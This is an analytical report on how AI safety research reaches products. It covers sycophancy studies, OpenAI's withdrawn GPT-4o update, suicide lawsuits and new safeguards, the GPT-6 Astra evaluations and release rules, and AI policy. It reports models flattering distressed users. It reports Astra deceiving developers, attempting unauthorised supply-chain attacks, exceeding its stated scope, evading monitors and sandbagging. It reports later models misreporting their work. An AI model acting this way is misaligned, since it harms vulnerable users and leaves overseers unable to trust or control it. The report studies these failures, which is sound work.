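- They credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team looked for a cause there. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's training data, judging which was stronger on each of 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. If two answers were otherwise equal, the largest effect of a single feature was to raise the probability that people preferred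 the stronger answer from 50% to about 56%. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

When a user held a false belief, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured corrections that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the answer that agreed 45% of the time. The researchers picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to unusually persuasive flattery rather than everyday answers.

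### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

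OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and its own researchers were studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

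Sharma and colleagues had published their code and test questions about 18 months earlier. Their test for biased comments might well have caught the excessive praise. The tests dealt with facts and pieces of writing, so it is less certain that any would have caught the encouragement of anger or impulsive acts.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and said that behavioural problems could block a launch, even when user trials looked good. This is a transfer in the wide sense, because researchers had learned to measure sycophancy before OpenAI made it part of its release decisions.

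### Where the flattery comes from

Later studies have complicated the idea that human ratings make models sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate written answers, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

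One of the models, OLMo 3, abandoned correct answers under pressure 78.4% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions. The rate fell to 60.5% after imitation training, then rose to 63.8% after preference training and 67.9% in the final version. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The result also doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, which concerns one new reward in one product.

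*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives that explanation some support. The Meta team separated deserved agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In three datasets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the answer they like. In a dataset from annotators recruited in five countries, it was −2.3 points, meaning they chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often. A Chatbot Arena vote is more like a thumbs-up than a paid annotator's judgement is.

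Personalisation increased inappropriate agreement more than the other sources of pressure the team studied. Placing a user profile directly before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The profiles described invented people, so the effect on real users may differ. OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

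Flattery can also change how people behave. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a 2026 *Science* study in which 11 models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, sycophantic answers made people more certain they were right and less willing to settle a disagreement.

### The lawsuits

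In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide, and she alleged that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot played a part. Character.AI announced a year later that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others.

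In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed any harm to his "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of the product.

More lawsuits followed. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counted seven over psychological harm in 2025. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The complaints give only the plaintiffs' account, and a suicide rarely has a single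 cause that a chat log could establish.

ChatGPT already had some safeguards before these cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the month the Raines sued, says that since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and direct people to crisis lines. Classifiers also blocked answers that went against this training. But OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the training could become less reliable in long conversations. It said it had planned to write about this later but did so early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The lawsuits may therefore have hastened work that was partly under way.

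### What OpenAI added

The company then introduced several safeguards within nine months:

- **Routing, September 2025.** When ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, it passes the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said such models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).
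- **Parental controls, September 29, 2025.** OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how parents can connect their account to a teenager's. They can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory and image generation. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case, and OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification when they see signs of acute distress.
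- **New training, October 3, 2025.** OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers and rated the results.
- **Age prediction, January 20, 2026.** A separate model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and ChatGPT then restricts content such as depictions of self-harm and romantic role play.
- **Safety summaries, announced May 14, 2026.** A model writes short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk when the same person starts a new one.

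The retraining builds a safeguard into the model, and most of the other safeguards operate at runtime. Parental controls protect a teenager only if the family sets them up, which is one reason for a company to estimate users' ages itself.

California made some of these measures mandatory. Its Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Because the duties for minors depend on what the operator knows, they may not protect a teenager whom the operator mistakes for an adult.

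### How many people need help, and how often they get it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common sensitive conversations are and how the October retraining changed ChatGPT's answers. "Acceptable answers" means the share of answers that met OpenAI's own standards in an automated test of difficult conversations.

| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, retrained GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
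|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Possible excessive emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 0.15% is 750,000 people a week. Because these conversations are rare, false alarms make the estimate uncertain. OpenAI also warned that its figures could change materially as its methods improve.

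The test scores can't be applied to those 750,000 people. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly, so the 9% failure rate for suicide is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also reported a 65% fall in unsatisfactory answers about suicide in live traffic, but didn't give the rate before or after. Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, which limits how precise any of these scores can be. Based on the scores, a large improvement is still likely, although OpenAI designed the tests and trained the model to meet the same standards.

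OpenAI's age prediction model uses an account's age, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Error rates for age prediction are harder to find, but Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model classified minors as adults about 12% of the time.

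Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and ChatGPT's age-detection model identifies 88% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would put 88 minors and 45 adults into the teenage version, and miss 12 minors. OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is unsure, which should reduce the number of missed minors but inconvenience more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were put into the teenage version. They can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company, which some consider an invasion of privacy. When OpenAI first announced age checks, it called them "a privacy compromise for adults" that it thought worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

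Mistaking a minor for an adult matters more if the adult version contains more harmful material. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content, and Keegan reports that the company's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed it. OpenAI later delayed the feature, it said, to focus on other products. If so, safety concerns did not cause the delay, though it still kept the feature away from teenagers misclassified as adults.

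### Long conversations

A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, and the risk may become clear only gradually. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in August 2025. In October, it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations.

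OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe answers in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but again gave no starting rate. A model that answers safely 95% of the time can give at most about 5% more safe answers. So unless the 50% refers to a fall in failures, either the new tests were much harder or the October result did not hold for later models. The figure is evidence of progress on the new tests, and a sign that the problem was far from solved in October.

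The safety summaries extend this protection from one conversation to the next. They raised safe answers about suicide and self-harm by 39% in tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and those written without them, so this safeguard appears to avoid the over-refusal that made the weapons filters unpopular. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they may contain mistakes about people's mental health.

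### Languages other than English

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death from complications of epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT, writing in Chinese, encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors. TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin yanlış yönlendirmesi sonucu nöbet geçirerek ölen kadının ebeveynleri OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that they also claim the company had not built suitable safeguards into its Chinese conversations. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a version that is no longer available, and that newer versions are better at recognising when something needs urgent attention.

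Other evidence is consistent with the parents' claim, but there is little of it. Digital Trends, citing an investigation by the magazine Rest of World, reports that filters that work in English may perform worse or be easier to bypass in other languages. It also gives examples of dangerous mistranslations involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, including "intravenous insecticides" for "intravenous antibiotics". Translation errors don't show how a chatbot would respond to a suicidal person. OpenAI's October 2025 scores could have helped show this, since its clinicians had practised in 60 countries, but the company did not break the scores down by language.

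### Who should have done this work

Critics regard these cases as evidence that the AI safety research community neglected ordinary harms. Strauss and colleagues, who found few company papers on high-stakes uses, argue that lawsuits are a useful guide to what researchers should study. They cite the suits against Character.AI and complain that companies' risk reports concentrate on malicious users and ignore similar harm from products that work as the company intended. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 gives the complaint some support. It described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI says that its goal is to be helpful and that it does not measure success by how much time people spend using ChatGPT.

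Defenders of the AI safety community reply that this work belongs to product teams and the trust-and-safety staff who deal with abuse and harmful content, and that the community deliberately chose to focus on catastrophic risks. Companies hear about ordinary harms from customers, journalists and courts, but few people outside the community study harms that haven't happened yet. Much of the knowledge behind the new safeguards also came from psychiatry and child development, in which AI safety researchers have no special expertise.

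The AI safety community did study sycophancy, an ordinary harm, so the division of labour, though sensible, doesn't fit its history. Anthropic researchers wrote the 2023 paper with funding from Open Philanthropy and MATS, starting from a worry that models might learn to please their supervisors while doing the wrong thing. OpenAI gave the team access to its models and had its own staff working on related problems, but nobody had made the research results a condition of release.

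OpenAI also could not rely on its customers to reveal the problem before launch, since the people who tried the April update liked it. The flattery became apparent within three days of wider use. Harm to a distressed person in a private conversation is much harder to notice, and that person may give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

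## Capability evaluations, company safety frameworks and policy proposals

OpenAI let an existing sycophancy test block a launch. Practitioners use the same reasoning to defend dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm. They argue that an evaluation counts as deployed safety work when its result changes a release. OpenAI's Astra models are the best test of this claim so far. Between September and November 2026, the company released one with its strongest hacking abilities restricted, withheld another and released a third.

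### From a test to a release decision

An evaluation affects a product in four steps:

1. Testers measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer.
2. The developer compares the result with a threshold in its frontier safety framework.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework requires.
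4. The developer judges whether those safeguards are good enough, then releases the model, restricts it or withholds it.

A capability evaluation protects nobody if the test is too easy, the threshold is too high, the safeguards are too weak, or managers release the model regardless of the result.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up the development of AI itself). OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that, in its own judgment, "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

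In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that can exploit only flaws already described meets neither condition.

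### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

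OpenAI acted before it had proof, as Anthropic had when it introduced its weapons classifiers. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face intrusion as reasons for that summer's pause in training. The evaluation therefore led OpenAI to change its practices several weeks before it had a product to release.

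OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

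Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results support the rating better than the perfect benchmark score does, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

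OpenAI then had to guard against people who might misuse Astra and against Astra acting without permission. Some of the test results were reassuring and one was not:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refused forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI: tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

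A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but it would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. OpenAI therefore keeps classifiers around the model and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

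The UK institute's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in the simulation, Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers and tried to insert malicious code into open-source software. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. In some runs Astra continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes identified an action as out of scope, then went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

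The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI's zero and the institute's 29.2% can both be correct. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face intrusion and had paid special attention in training to respect for security restrictions, so Astra could have learned to avoid a similar intrusion and still cause a different kind of accident. In a third test, which simulated more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may therefore behave better in ordinary work and worse when it has the opportunity to carry out a simulated attack.

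When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. When that happens, a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

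The practitioners' claim holds for this release. The evaluation led to restricted access and a release gate, and it contributed to a monitor that runs in a live product, which is a runtime safeguard even in the narrow sense. The evaluation was not the only cause, since OpenAI had strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February and would probably have added monitors after the Hugging Face intrusion anyway. Of these measures, the limits on advanced hacking work are the most clearly due to the rating.

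OpenAI also found a weakness in the monitor before the release. Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it did so undetected, and when asked to carry out sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. These findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade detection, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. But they concern the monitor, which OpenAI added as a safeguard in case training had failed to make Astra behave.

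OpenAI alone made the decision, but outsiders contributed to the evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from OpenAI has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but said on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

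Jain also described a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. It is annoying when an agent stops at a locked folder, but a more persistent agent may find a way in that its user never approved. Training for persistence can therefore produce behaviour that a safety team is trying to prevent.

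Jain's reasons concerned the model's behavior rather than the danger of its abilities. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level, and OpenAI released it. The strictest decision of the year therefore depended on a standard of conduct rather than a capability threshold, and the press reports give no figure for that standard. This supports the claim that testing can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that dangerous-capability evaluations can.

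The public has only OpenAI's own account of its motives. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards, but that report also concerns the company's own assessment. The explanation is believable because it was unflattering and came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But Sam Altman had called for slower AI development that same month, so showing restraint had some publicity value.

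About seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while the two companies were competing hard for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card, quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model and its smaller companion performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

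That fault resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, which was how the model reported its work to users. The comparisons thezvi quotes show that the new version is worse on this point than GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had. The fault may be milder than it was in GPT-6.1, but the quoted comparisons don't include that model, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on it.

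The new models had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. It gave the version that refuses fewer hacking requests to a smaller group of approved users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra kept the Critical rating in cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating in self-improvement. The company again responded with more monitoring and stronger containment instead of withholding the model.

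GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This threatens the first step of the chain, because a model that holds back in a test scores too low, and the developer may then omit safeguards the model needs. In biology, OpenAI's own tests found slightly worse results at the High level, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The blog thezvi suspects that the model sensed the tests and underperformed, but offers this only as its best fit to the data. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflict. OpenAI rated the model High in biology despite the lower scores, so any underperformance did not remove the safeguards that come with that rating.

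### Rules that companies write and revise

In all these cases, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were adequate. Critics object that a company can change such rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic did so in February 2026. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

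Anthropic's reason was that if one company pauses while a close rival continues, someone will still build the dangerous model, possibly a less careful developer. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but every other company can make the same argument. It also removes the obligation to pause when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic kept some safety restrictions after dropping the pledge. Four months later, it released Claude Fable 5 with an unpopular biology filter, which a company that no longer took its release rules seriously would be unlikely to do. This is compatible with the revision, which weakened a promise about development rather than release. OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 also show that a leading company will sometimes accept delays and lost sales for safety reasons. In each case,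 though, the company acted voluntarily.

Another objection is that inspection finds faults without removing them. OpenAI protected customers from GPT-6.1 by withholding it, but did not thereby learn how to build a persistent agent that also reports its work honestly. Seven weeks later, the company still had a version of the reporting problem.

However, a framework that blocks a release can lead a company to fix safety problems. OpenAI could not release GPT-6 Astra under its own framework without stronger safeguards, and its new training methods raised the refusal rate on jailbreaks from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI already knew how to reduce jailbreaks, but researchers may first have to find a method that works for honest reporting, and a company that delays a release by seven weeks may not wait for them to find one.

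### Policy proposals that nobody promotes

Researchers in AI governance, who study the rules and institutions that could make AI safer, mostly have even less influence over products, because a legislature, government department or company board has to act on their results first. In a 2025 essay, a policy advocate whose organisation had drafted model legislation for the US Congress argued that most of this research is too academic and abstract to have much effect. The advocate wrote that good ideas do not spread through politics by themselves, and that the field had at least three researchers for every person promoting their proposals. As a result, the essay argued, many proposals were "orphaned", with nobody to take them to people who could implement them.

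The ratio is the advocate's own estimate, and it depends on who counts as a researcher, since many people at think tanks both write papers and brief officials. A three-to-one ratio would divide the estimated 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy in 2025 into about 375 researchers and 125 advocates. The advocate also wanted funders to move money from research to advocacy, which would benefit organisations like the advocate's own.

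The examples are more persuasive than the ratio:

- In 2020, the think tank GovAI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. It suggested rates, but nobody had drafted a clause that a company could add to its charter.
- In 2021, another group proposed that the US government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards. Nobody had written the letter for an official to sign.
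- A 2023 paper worked out how often inspectors would need to visit large computing centres to detect the training of powerful models. It remained unclear who would inspect them, who would pay for the changes to hardware and what the penalties would be.
- The advocate's own organisation supported compulsory insurance for developers but never settled how much cover they should need.

Drafting a bill can also reveal problems that a literature review misses, because the drafters have to decide which part of government would act. When the advocate's organisation wrote its bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. The organisation considered NIST, the US standards agency, but NIST employees said the agency was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. The organisation concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory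 office.

In reply, someone at another organisation argued that more people agree about the risks of AI than about the solutions, so explaining the risks might achieve more than promoting a particular policy. The commenter also thought the safety movement was badly coordinated, with every group pushing its own idea. Their group was working on "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross, because even rival countries have an interest in preventing the worst outcomes. Most leading companies had already accepted the principle of such limits at a summit in Seoul.

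But the commenter conceded that these red lines were still too vague to implement. This tends to support the original complaint, because a widely accepted principle is of little use to an official who needs a rule to enforce. On coordination, the advocate answered that, in their experience, meetings between groups had helped somewhat, but organisations with different funders, principles and interests don't adopt a common plan just because they share information.

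### What the new laws require

The advocate also warned that the field was on course for "essentially zero policy change", which was too pessimistic. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

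The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

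The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to have safeguards but largely lets them choose which ones. The California and New York laws mainly require documents and reports. They do not set a capability level at which a developer must install a filter or cancel a release.

Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives the state some power to enforce promises that were previously voluntary. A developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

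A release like GPT-6 Astra would be difficult to challenge under such a law. OpenAI has promised to deploy very capable models only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show that OpenAI had broken this promise, California would have to prove that the safeguards fell short of a standard the company wrote.

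## Why some research reaches products and some does not

OpenAI wrote the standard for releasing GPT-6 Astra, built the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. Companies had almost as much control over the other six lines of work. In the table, "first deployment" means the earliest clear use among the cases already described.

| Line of work | First research | First deployment | Delay | Who built it | What prompted it | Cost to the product | Sense in which it counts |
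|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 2017, with simpler versions from 2012 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 5 years | OpenAI, including its alignment team | Models that ignored instructions | Paid human ratings, but customers liked the result | Wide only |
| Weapons classifiers | Early 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 4 months | Anthropic's safety researchers | The company's safety policy | Extra computing and blocked harmless questions | Narrow |
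| Activation probes | 2025 as a misuse detector; probes are older | Gemini, by January 2026 | A year or less | Google DeepMind and another group at Google | Need for a cheap check on misuse | Very little computing; some false alarms | Narrow |
| Automated approval in coding agents | No obvious first paper | Claude Code, March 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Approval fatigue and demand for agents that work alone | Some harmless actions blocked | Narrow |
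| Monitors on a laboratory's own agents | 2025 | OpenAI, about October 2025 | Under a year | OpenAI | Internal coding agents; later, the Hugging Face intrusion | Computing and paused work | Runtime safeguard, but outside customer products |
| Sycophancy tests and protections for distressed users | 2023 | Release test, after April 2025 | About 18 months | OpenAI, later with clinicians | A withdrawn update, then lawsuits | Adults treated as minors; some loss of privacy | Wide for tests and retraining; narrow for routing and age prediction |
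| Capability evaluations and release rules | No obvious first paper | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic and OpenAI, with outside testers | The companies' own frameworks | Restricted features and a withheld model | Mostly wide |

The delays aren't strictly comparable, because the first paper on Constitutional Classifiers described something close to a finished product component, while the 2017 paper on human feedback dealt with Atari games and simulated robots. Counting from the first research on filtering chatbots would give the classifiers a longer delay.

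In every row of the table, the company that owned the product built the safeguard, sometimes with outside help. But the table includes only research that produced something. RTBAS, the research system that asks users only about risky actions, had reached none of 21 agent products by April 2026. A team inside Google DeepMind worked on sparse autoencoders, but a simpler tool performed better. Working inside the company therefore helps, but it isn't enough when a method performs worse than the alternative.

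### What researchers are rewarded for

Academic careers depend on publishing something new. Making a known method cheap and dependable takes longer and may not yield a paper, so researchers have reason to stop at a promising result. The evidence for this is indirect, but it suggests that researchers can get credit for a benchmark that nobody uses. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that the team had put its benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any model developer used it. The industry interviewees based their own safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks.

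*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justified their scale. Developers may prefer a fixed list with a pass rate because it is easier to build and publish than an estimate of real harm, but Yu and colleagues did not ask them about their motives.

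The weapons classifiers don't fit this explanation well. Their designers reused a decades-old idea, a check that takes little computing followed by one that takes more, and published a paper whose most convincing result was lower computing costs. Researchers can publish engineering improvements, at least when their employer needs them.

Funders also influence what researchers study, and one foundation appears in the acknowledgements of far more safety papers than any other. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger and directs attention to rare catastrophes. In the comments under an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, one reader also complained that researchers without money of their own must fit their plans to whoever will pay them. Another replied that the UK's AI Security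 Institute had courted academics with a £15 million grant round and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Neither comment establishes whether a different funder would have produced more safeguards.

Two cases count against blaming funders who worry about catastrophes for research not reaching products. Open Philanthropy and MATS supported the 2023 sycophancy research, which produced tests relevant to a fault in ChatGPT. The weapons filters came directly from concern about catastrophe and are among the best-documented runtime safeguards.

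Hiring may reinforce the emphasis on measurement, because people hired to measure risks will mostly produce measurements. Someone who runs a job board for the field reports rapid growth in vacancies for evaluations, red-teaming and preparedness, but gives no counts. However, the same account also lists jobs in preventing misuse of live services, and evaluators sometimes help improve safeguards, as Apollo Research did with Claude Code's automated approval.

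### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark can also reward work that has nothing to do with safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how often models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They proceeded as follows:

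1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
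3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

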